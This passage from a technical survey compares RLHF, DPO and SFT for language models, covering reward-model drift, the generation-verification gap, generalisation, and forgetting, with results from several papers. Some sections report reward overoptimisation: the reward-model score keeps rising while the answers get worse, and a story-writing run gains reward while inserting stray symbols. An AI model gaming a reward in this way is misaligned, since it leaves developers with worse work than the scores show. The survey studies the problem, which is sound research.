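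Research on mathematical reasoning makes strong claims for the value of training on bad answers. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) reports an eightfold gain in efficiency from using incorrect model-written solutions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also argues for penalising wrong answers. However, a mathematical answer is usually clearly right or wrong, while the rejected answer in a human comparison may be good and only slightly worse than the preferred one.

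Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows how penalties can backfire when good answers are labeled "bad". They compared their method with ThinkPrune, which uses reinforcement learning with the same kind of length limit and gives negative weight to solutions that exceed it.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | 56.8%, with 2,806 tokens | 69.7%, with 4,188 tokens |
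| SFT on fresh, filtered solutions | 59.9%, with 2,186 tokens | 72.8%, with 2,454 tokens |

Zhao and colleagues think ThinkPrune did worse because it punished correct solutions that were slightly too long, while their own method ignored them. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation. But the result shows that a method without negative weights can beat one that has them. Their method also didn't reduce the range of problems the models could solve. The share solved at least once in many attempts went from 73.5% to 73.6% for the smaller model and from 84.6% to 85.7% for the larger.

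### The judge goes out of date too

Goldberg's learner needs a teacher who answers truthfully. RLHF replaces the teacher with a reward model trained on comparisons of older answers. As training continues, the policy's fresh samples include answers unlike any in those comparisons, so the reward model's feedback becomes less reliable.

Tang and colleagues had the preference model judge pairs of answers from different stages of the online run and compared its choices with those of the 11-billion-parameter judge. The two agreed less often as the policy moved away from the original answers. This helps explain why the quality of the answers rose and then fell during training, even in the online runs. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

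Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why more comparisons of the same kind may not help. No reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in the comparisons. Those answers usually come from the SFT model, and the best approximation for a later policy's answers is generally different.

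Suppose people like summaries of about 60 tokens best, and the SFT model writes summaries of 20 to 50 tokens. A simple reward model that can only learn to prefer longer or shorter summaries will learn to prefer longer ones. It will judge every pair from the SFT model correctly, so even a million such comparisons would not reveal the error. But once the policy writes summaries of 100 tokens, the reward model will push it towards 200.

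The obvious solution is to have people compare the new policy's answers, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons and give more weight to the pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. If π₁ is the SFT model and π the current policy, the weight of a pair is

w = [π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)] / [π₁(y⁺ | x) · π₁(y⁻ | x)]

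If the current policy is twice as likely as the SFT model to write the chosen answer and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of six. Retraining after every update would take too long, so it happens after a fixed number of updates. The method reportedly does better than ordinary PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm, without any new human labels.

The weights can become extreme for long answers. If the current policy makes each token 10% more likely, a 50-token answer becomes about 117 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of nearly 14,000. A few pairs could then determine almost everything the reward model learns. Ackermann and colleagues describe a standard way to limit this by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.1 reduces the weight of 14,000 to about 2.6, but the correction is then only partial.

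Weighting the old comparisons also can't provide direct evidence of what people think of a behaviour that appears in none of the stored answers. If the policy starts inventing quotations and no stored answer contains an invented quotation, the developer needs people to compare some of the new answers.

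## If sampling adds no information, why does a reward model help?

After people have compared responses, no step in RLHF adds evidence about what they like, including retraining the reward model on those comparisons. DPO learns from the same comparisons, so it has all the human information that RLHF has.

The data-processing inequality is a rule in information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. Turning people's choices into a reward model can therefore only lose information. Swamy and colleagues add that sampling isn't necessary in principle, because a program with enough time could compute the best policy from the reward model alone. Yet online training with a reward model usually works better than offline training.

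### When the detour makes no difference

Any policy can serve as a reward model if its score for an answer is the log-probability it gives that answer:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is a token-wise reward model, because the score is a sum over tokens. A typical reward model takes the whole answer as input and outputs one number.

Suppose a developer fits a whole-answer model and a policy to the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. If the two can represent exactly the same scoring functions and training always finds the best fit, then the best whole-answer model r̂ and the best policy π̂ give the same scores, so r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y | x).

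For simplicity, Swamy and colleagues first replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, the entropy H(π) = −E[log π(y | x)]. Reinforcement learning then maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] + H(π) = E[log π̂(y | x) − log π(y | x)] = −KL(π ‖ π̂), with y drawn from π

KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best result is therefore π̂, the policy that direct training already produced.

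Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and people prefer A to B 75% of the time. The reward model learns to score A higher than B by log 3, and reinforcement learning then produces a policy that writes A 75% of the time. Training the policy directly on the preferences also makes A three times as likely as B.

A second theorem adds the reference model back. If the SFT model writes A only 10% of the time, RLHF with β = 1 and DPO both triple the odds of A, from 1:9 to 1:3, so both end up writing A 25% of the time. This theorem also assumes that the network can represent the ideal policies exactly. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover.

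The proof that a simple variant of SPIN matches plain SFT is short. Swamy and colleagues use a linear loss, the difference between the log-probabilities of the demonstration and of the model's own sample, and its gradient has two parts:

−E[∇ log π(y | x)] over human answers + E[∇ log π(y | x)] over the model's own answers

The first part is the SFT gradient. The second is zero on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient in reinforcement learning. The two updates therefore match on average for any family of models. SPIN may still differ from SFT when it uses a curved loss like DPO's, because the weight on each pair then depends on both answers and the second part need not average to zero.

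### The same comparisons, with and without a reward model

To see where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the 2020 Reddit summaries and comparisons. They used the DPO loss and the same settings for both online and offline training. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same comparisons.

For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries of 600 new posts with human-written ones. The table gives average win rates over three training runs.

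| Training after SFT | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same number of training steps. The last row is most fairly compared with two passes of DPO, which it beat by 7 points. A win rate on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance, but the main pattern is probably not.

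This procedure was only loosely online. To save computing time, the policy generated all its samples in one batch before training began, so they went out of date as it learned. Continually refreshed samples therefore can't explain this gap, although they might have widened it.

### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded that a policy learns more from its own samples. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why, since the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the old data.

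Song and colleagues do offer a mechanism, which is that offline training can't keep the policy close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding the missing KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. They also point out that their own online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This last argument is weak because DPO's regulariser acts only on the answers in the training pairs, so it restrains what the policy writes more effectively when those answers are the policy's own.

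A third possibility is that redundant samples make the best policy easier to find. Filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, even if the original squares already determined the solution. To test this, the team added prompts from the SFT data, which nearly tripled the number of prompts used for online training. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. Extra samples therefore don't help much beyond a certain point, but the first batch could still have made the search easier.

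The advantage of reward models doesn't seem to come from learning better than policies do from varied data. The Reddit comparisons include answers from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower set using only the SFT model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. If variety were the reason, the gap should have shrunk, but it didn't.

| Training after SFT, 1.4 billion parameters | Original comparisons | Narrower comparisons |
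|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 65.2% |

Online training after DPO still added 8 points, although that run had twice as much training as DPO alone. But when online training started from the SFT model, its lead over DPO fell from 6 points to 2. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both methods were then learning from the SFT model's summaries, DPO with labels from GPT-4o and online training with labels from the reward model. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also supports Tang and colleagues, because sampling from the policy's starting point added little once the stored answers came from there too.

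The last of the five explanations is that reward models generalise better to new answers. To test this, the team compared a whole-answer reward model, a token-wise one, and the one implied by DPO, which is token-wise and measured relative to the reference model. They checked how much probability each gave to people's choices in comparisons it hadn't seen, where a coin flip would score 0.5.

| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
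|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Token-wise | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Implied by DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

When the same models picked the best of up to 25 new summaries, they ranked in the same order once the samples were large enough. So the whole-answer model generalises better, which is consistent with the explanation. But it also fits new comparisons of the familiar kind better, and the theorems don't explain why.

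### Checking a route and finding one

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, the generation-verification gap, which is that for many tasks it is easier to learn to judge an answer than to produce a good one. In their maze example, a model learning to judge routes only needs examples showing that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall beat all others, while a model learning to walk the maze needs examples that establish the best direction in every cell.

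In a maze with 400 cells, the walker has to learn up to 400 separate choices, while the judge applies one rule everywhere. A computer can try many routes and use the rule to find one that works. This search takes computing time, but it needs no more examples from people.

The argument for language models also depends on how neural networks learn. A large network could represent either a simple reward model or a complicated policy, but there is a good deal of evidence that networks trained in the usual way learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If the rule behind people's preferences is simpler than the policy that best satisfies it, a network can learn the rule fairly well from a limited set of comparisons but would learn the policy only poorly from the same data.

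Swamy and colleagues conclude that RLHF needs less data because it only has to search policies that are best for some simple reward model. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the stored comparisons but aren't best for any simple reward model. They prove that DPO would find the same policy as RLHF if it could search only the smaller set and the network could represent the best policy for each simple reward model. In practice, nobody knows how to restrict the search except by training a reward model first.

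DPO can't easily learn the simple rule because it learns scores for tokens. For the best policy, the score of writing token a after the text s so far is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp r(y), summed over all answers y that begin with s and then a

Even if r is simple, Q has to account for every way the answer might continue. In the maze, Q would score a left turn by all the routes that start with it. One line of arithmetic turns Q into a policy, so a model that has learned Q has already learned to write. Finding Q from r takes a hard search, which reinforcement learning carries out.

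If this is right, the reward model's benefit doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. The inequality limits how much information the comparisons contain, but it doesn't guarantee that a network can extract all of it with every training method.

Judging summaries seems to take a smaller network than writing them. In best-of-n sampling, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Pairing a small policy with a larger reward model didn't help either, whereas using a larger policy did. Noisy human labels might instead explain these results, by limiting all the reward models to about the same accuracy.

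### Tasks where judging is no easier

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment used two-word summaries. If an answer were a single token, the best policy could be computed directly from the scores, without searching over continuations, and a two-word answer is close to that case. GPT-4o wrote and judged the training pairs. DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and further online training added only about one percentage point.

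The other test made judging harder. It scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. The reward model wasn't given the human summary, so judging well would have required predicting it, and a model that could predict it could also write it. DPO scored 0.354, and online training after it scored 0.352. A second pass of DPO scored 0.358, so there was still some room for improvement.

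Both results match the prediction, and few papers on this question make one that could fail. But other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so the stored comparisons leave fewer possible answers uncovered. 25 short samples also probably include many duplicates, which leaves the reward model little to choose from. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was probably inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model would help little under any of the explanations.

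The hypothesis also implies that the gap should disappear with enough data, because a model could eventually learn even the complicated policy from enough comparisons. When Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the Reddit comparisons, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points. They infer that closing it would take far more data than the full set. That may be true, but nobody has yet confirmed the prediction. The gap in this experiment was also wider than the 6 points in the main comparison, so its true size is uncertain.

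### A judge that cannot write

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges the claim that a token-wise reward model must learn to generate good answers in order to judge them. DPO's implied score is β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), so it depends on how much more likely an answer has become, not on how likely it is. To score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one, the policy only has to raise the probability ratio of each correct answer to each wrong one by a factor of at least e^(δ/β).

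If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7. So if the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, the trained policy could rank every pair correctly and still write fewer than three in a million.

The researchers tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, the token-wise model was right 99.3% of the time and the whole-answer model 98.0%. But the token-wise model couldn't write a single correct route, even for networks it had trained on.

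So a token-wise model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, at least on this task. Razin and colleagues think token-wise models usually do worse than whole-answer models because they rely too much on exact wording. Raising a token-wise model's score for one answer may not raise its score for a paraphrase in different tokens, and can even lower it. A whole-answer model bases its score on the network's internal representation of the text, which can be similar for an answer and its paraphrase.

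They trained six models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on general assistant data. The whole-answer versions did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but the token-wise versions did as well or better on mathematics and code, which would be surprising if they simply generalised worse.

This supplies the mechanism missing from the fifth explanation. A policy's new samples are worded differently from the stored answers, so a reward model that depends less on wording should label them more accurately. It could then help even if the rule it learns is no simpler than the policy.

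It also helps explain why Tang and colleagues' offline policies ranked answers well but wrote worse answers than online policies did. With online sampling, the ability to rank answers can be used to improve the answers a policy writes. This doesn't work in the network problem because the policy wrote no correct routes, so even a perfect judge would have had none to reward.

### What people recognise but could not write

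A different claim, which often goes by a similar name, is that people can recognise a better answer than they could write. The *Llama 2* team gave this as a reason for preferring comparisons to demonstrations. If this is true, comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack. For example, the man's own summary of the beach post didn't make clear that it was his first ever date, so a labeller who prefers a summary that does is giving the developer information the man's summary lacked.

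Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis is about networks rather than people. It compares two ways of learning from the same human choices, and neither has more information than the other. The hypothesis could hold even if annotators wrote as well as they judged. Their comparisons might then add little to their demonstrations, but the judging rule could still be easier for a network to learn. The hypothesis could also fail where people judge better than they write. They might recognise excellent translations that they couldn't produce, but by a standard so intricate that a network would need as much data to learn it as to learn to translate.

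RLHF uses extra human data, so the information puzzle doesn't arise when comparing it with SFT on demonstrations. In the Pythia experiment, offline DPO raised the smaller model's win rate by 23.5 points over SFT, and switching to online DPO added 6.4 points. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the comparisons without a separate reward model, though the 23.5 points also include the effects of everything else DPO changes, such as training against bad answers.

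The generation-verification gap could still matter when a developer has only demonstrations. The developer can fit a reward model that scores demonstrations above other answers and then train the policy on that reward. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, did better than plain SFT. If the rule for recognizing good demonstrations is simpler than the rule for writing them, part of RLHF's advantage might be available without any comparisons.

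### One task, one loss and a model as judge

The main weakness of the Pythia experiments is their narrow range. Nearly all of them involve Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens. The hypothesis suggests that the gap should grow on longer tasks that need planning, but the team didn't test this.

Setlur's *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal* compares methods that use a verifier with methods that copy successful solutions, on mathematics problems and for models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The verifier's advantage grows with longer outputs and more training data, provided the starting model already solves problems in varied ways and with varied success. This supports the view that verification helps on harder tasks. But an answer checker in mathematics may know the correct answers, in which case it adds outside information and its advantage is not puzzling.

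The experiments use the DPO loss throughout to rule out a better optimiser as the cause of the gap. As a result, they don't test RLHF with PPO, which uses graded scores and keeps sampling as the policy changes. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap with a different loss and continual sampling, so the gap probably doesn't depend on using DPO, though its cause might.

GPT-4o judged the summaries, and online training could have exploited its preferences more than offline training did. To check this without using GPT-4o, Swamy and colleagues measured how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for distance from the reference model. Online training still did better, though no human raters judged the summaries.

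### Measuring the gap in stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, looked for a generation-verification gap in short fiction, where no answer key exists, and did use human judges. They define the gap as

gap = E[quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own] − E[quality of one answer]

In one experiment, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote several stories for each prompt and compared every pair of their own stories. GPT-5.2 then judged the story that won most often against other stories by the same model. The chosen story won more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. Its win rate rose with the number of stories and was higher for the larger model. The experiment compares a model's judging with its own writing, so it doesn't directly measure which is easier to learn.

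For two answers, the gap is the product of two quantities:

gap = (average difference in quality) × (judge's accuracy − ½)

Suppose the quality of two stories differs by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model picks the better one 65% of the time, with each pair weighted by its difference in quality. Using the model's choice then improves average quality by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 over picking at random. The gain disappears if all the stories are equally good or the model can't tell them apart, and it becomes negative if the model tends to prefer the worse story.

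Motwani and colleagues also prove that a small, idealised step of reinforcement learning on these judgements raises average quality roughly in proportion to the gap. The proof covers only one step at a time, and the gap can shrink or reverse as training changes the stories.

To delay that point, their method uses a fixed copy of the original model as the judge and has it compare stories on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character. They add a new criterion to the reward every 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion for longer, the stories kept improving on that criterion but got worse overall after about step 100.

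Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The training used no new human comparisons. In tests judged by GPT-5.2, the trained models' win rate over their original versions rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

How the judge gave its verdicts mattered a lot. The table shows win rates against the original 4-billion-parameter model, again with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

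| Judgement used in training | All criteria from the start | Criteria added in turn |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparison of two stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparing stories worked much better than scoring them one at a time. When each story was scored on all the criteria at once, the training reward kept rising after the stories stopped improving, and some stories contained stray symbols mid-sentence.

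These results show that a model's own judgement can improve its writing, but they don't establish why reward models help in RLHF. The models had already been through instruction tuning, so some of their preferences among stories may have come from earlier human feedback. People also wrote the criteria. The training could have drawn on human information from both sources without anyone being asked to compare stories.

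## Does training on its own outputs generalise better and forget less?

Most comparisons between RLHF and SFT use test prompts similar to the training prompts. Real users ask for things developers didn't anticipate, which creates prompt shift, a difference between training and test prompts. Developers also want a model to keep its old abilities while it learns new ones. If training on a model's own outputs helps with either of these, comparisons on familiar prompts understate what RLHF adds.

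### RLHF on unfamiliar prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, and also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. For instruction following they used the AlpacaFarm models, whose SFT stage imitated GPT-3.5 rather than people. GPT-4 compared all the answers with reference answers.

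On summaries, best-of-16 did best, then RLHF, then SFT. The order was the same on news articles, which the models hadn't been trained to summarise, as on Reddit posts. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF kept its lead over SFT under this prompt shift but didn't extend it.

The instruction-following experiment included a mild shift to AlpacaEval, a set of instructions from several other datasets. It also included a larger shift to instructions with several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. RLHF beat both other methods on every set. On AlpacaEval, all three lost about the same amount of performance, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points. On the multi-step instructions, RLHF lost much less performance than SFT.

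Kirk and colleagues call their results mixed once they consider performance on familiar prompts. Best-of-16 also makes the results harder to interpret, because it beat RLHF on summaries without any training on the model's own outputs. Much of the benefit there must have come from the reward model, which lost little accuracy when the subject changed. It matched people's choices on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons.

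A small check with human judges is another reason for caution. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Two people judging the same summaries preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to show that GPT-4 was wrong, but it doesn't confirm that people see an advantage for RLHF under prompt shift.

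### Less variety

RLHF made the summaries much less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each post and measured how much their wording and meaning differed. They also ran the experiment on OPT, an older family of models from Meta. The table shows results for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters. Higher scores mean more variety.

| What the measure compares | SFT | RLHF |
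|---|---|---|
| Wording, summaries of the same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, summaries of the same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, summaries of different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, summaries of different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time for a given post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. With LLaMA, RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, which Kirk and colleagues take as evidence of mode collapse, a tendency to write in one style whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 didn't have this effect, so they conclude that using a reward model can't fully explain it.

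When the researchers strengthened the KL penalty by raising β from 0.01 to 1, the summaries generally got worse and also became less varied. This is puzzling, because a stronger penalty might be expected to restore variety by holding the policy near the SFT model, and a strong enough one should leave that model unchanged. The training may have worked badly at the high settings.

The loss of variety hardly matters to a reader who wants one good summary. It matters more for writing fiction and for best-of-n sampling, where picking the sample with the highest reward-model score doesn't help if all the samples are alike.

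### Several ways to be right

Models can lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning might cause less of it, and one explanation starts from the fact that many prompts have more than one correct answer.

Suppose a base model writes correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. One developer trains it to imitate demonstrations that all give B. Another lets the model write its own answers and trains it on the correct ones.

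| Policy | A | B | Wrong | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| Imitates only B | 0% | 100% | 0% | ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 |
| Keeps whatever is correct | 86% | 14% | 0% | ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 |

Both trained policies are always right, but the imitator had to give up an answer that was already good. The filtered policy is in fact the closest of all perfect policies. Let p be the base model and q* the filtered policy. For correct answers, p(y) = 0.7 · q*(y), so any policy q that writes only correct answers satisfies

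KL(q ‖ p) = E[log q(y) − log p(y)] = KL(q ‖ q*) + log(1/0.7), with y drawn from q

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals q*. Imitating B makes it 1.95, which accounts for the difference between 0.36 and 2.30.

Real reinforcement learning would probably favour A even more. If each answer has its own raw score, the first training step raises A's score six times as much as B's, because the model writes A six times as often. This could partly explain why RLHF reduces variety. Yet even if the model ended up writing only A, its KL divergence would be ln(1/0.6), or 0.51.

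Imitating demonstrations of A would also end at 0.51. In the example, imitation does harm only when the model would rarely have written the demonstrations itself, which fits the finding that models learn better from familiar text.

### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed and tested this explanation in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a verifiable reward (based on an automatic check of success rather than human preferences) and no KL penalty.

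The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same level of skill on the new task. With reinforcement learning, the language model's scores on six older tests, ranging from common sense to programming, barely changed. With SFT, the old abilities declined as the new one improved. When the new task was mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss in older abilities.

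To find the cause, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment in which a network labelled images of digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so an image could have several correct labels. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers used its accuracy on that task to measure how much it forgot.

The researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits. Both methods followed the same curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

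Their curve uses KL(base ‖ new), the opposite order from the worked example. Measured that way, both trained policies in the example are infinitely far from the base model, because the base model sometimes gives a wrong answer that they never give. If both policies instead give the wrong answer 1% of the time, and the imitator also gives A 1% of the time, the imitator's distance is 3.25 and the other policy's is 0.78, so the imitator is still farther from the base model.

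If distance from the original model is what matters, SFT should do well with demonstrations that stay close to that model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by working out which correct digit labels were closest to the original network's outputs. SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting.

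They then compared four methods on the chemistry questions to test whether reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers or from giving bad answers negative weight.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | Reinforcement learning with scores of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
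| Fixed outside data | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Changing the source made a large difference, while adding incorrect answers made little. This counts against Lai and colleagues (2025), who credited negative examples. The experiment is well designed but covers only one task and one model.

### How fresh must the answers be?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on following precise instructions, answering exam questions and solving arithmetic puzzles, again with verifiable rewards. The SFT answers came from a much larger Llama model and were filtered for correctness. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

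| Model and method | Instructions | Exam questions | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

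REINFORCE is a simple form of reinforcement learning that doesn't subtract a baseline, so wrong answers with a score of 0 get no weight. Models trained with it mostly kept their old abilities about as well as those trained with GRPO, which again suggests that negative weights aren't essential. But the REINFORCE models also learned less. On instruction following, Qwen lost about half a point elsewhere for each point it gained with REINFORCE, compared with about a quarter of a point with SFT.

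Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference either, except for the Llama models on instructions. The main remaining candidate for why the model forgets less is that it learns from fresh answers, written during training. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying when the answers were written. A model trained on correct answers it had written before training began still forgot a great deal, but when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data, it matched ordinary SFT's accuracy with little or no forgetting.

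They also saved the answers generated during a GRPO run and used them for SFT on another copy of the model. This copy improved slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. So training with an ordinary SFT loss kept most of the protection against forgetting, as long as the answers came from a model that was moving gradually away from its starting point.

The explanation based on distance does not easily account for the failure with answers written before training. In the worked example, filtering the base model's own answers gives the perfect policy closest to the base model, so training on them should be ideal. Yet the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on exam questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO, and moved much further from the base model. Chen and colleagues collected only five answers per prompt, and the model may have memorised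 that small sample instead of learning the distribution it came from.

### Doubts about the explanation

KL divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting in Chen and colleagues' models. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' curve explained 71%. The divergences were many times larger for the arithmetic puzzles than for the other tasks, so pooling all the tasks may hide a closer relationship within each one. But even within a single task, a larger divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. On exam questions, the small Llama model moved further from its starting point when trained on the larger model's answers than when trained on its own, but it forgot less.

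Theory gives a reason to expect exceptions. *RL's Razor* measures divergence on the new task, but forgetting happens on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a small divergence on the old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. A small divergence on the new task limits this loss only if the data for the two tasks are similar enough. For example, a model trained on arithmetic could stay close to its old arithmetic answers while its poetry changed completely.

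Chen and colleagues offer a different account, based on the direction of the KL divergence. In a simulation with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, minimising reverse KL moved the new curve into place and left the old one alone, while minimising forward KL took probability from the old curve. When the model had only one curve, minimising forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than minimising reverse KL.

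*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the two methods in this simulation had different targets. Forward KL fitted only the new data, while reverse KL fitted a mixture that included the old behaviour. This resembles practice, since SFT data often cover only the new task, but it means the simulation can't show that the direction of the divergence is responsible for the difference in results.

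The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, may matter more than who writes the answers. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied both the learning rate and the source of the training text in distillation. With forward KL, a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting and only slightly weakened the new skill. At the same learning rate, students trained on fixed text forgot slightly less than students trained on their own text in nearly every comparison.

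Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their SFT models then failed to learn the new task well, even with more training. The results may differ because a teacher's probabilities give much more information about each token than a single written answer does, so a student can learn more from each small update. If so, training on the model's own outputs isn't the only way to avoid forgetting, but it may be easier when no such teacher is available.

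### New rules for the same game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested generalisation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by training a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rules each time.

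All the models started with some SFT. The researchers then continued with either PPO, using a program to check the answers, or more SFT. The table gives accuracy under the new rules, measured per step for the navigation task.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
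| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The collapse under SFT is more striking than the gains from reinforcement learning, which were only 3 to 4 points in the card game. It also needs an explanation, since a model that has learned to navigate shouldn't lose the skill when the commands are renamed.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simple explanation. They used the same card game, along with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and saw a similar collapse. Then they gave the model new instructions, such as writing 1 for up and 2 for down, but scored its answers by the old rules. In Sokoban, its success returned to nearly the level it had reached in training. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it was ignoring the instructions because they had never changed during training.

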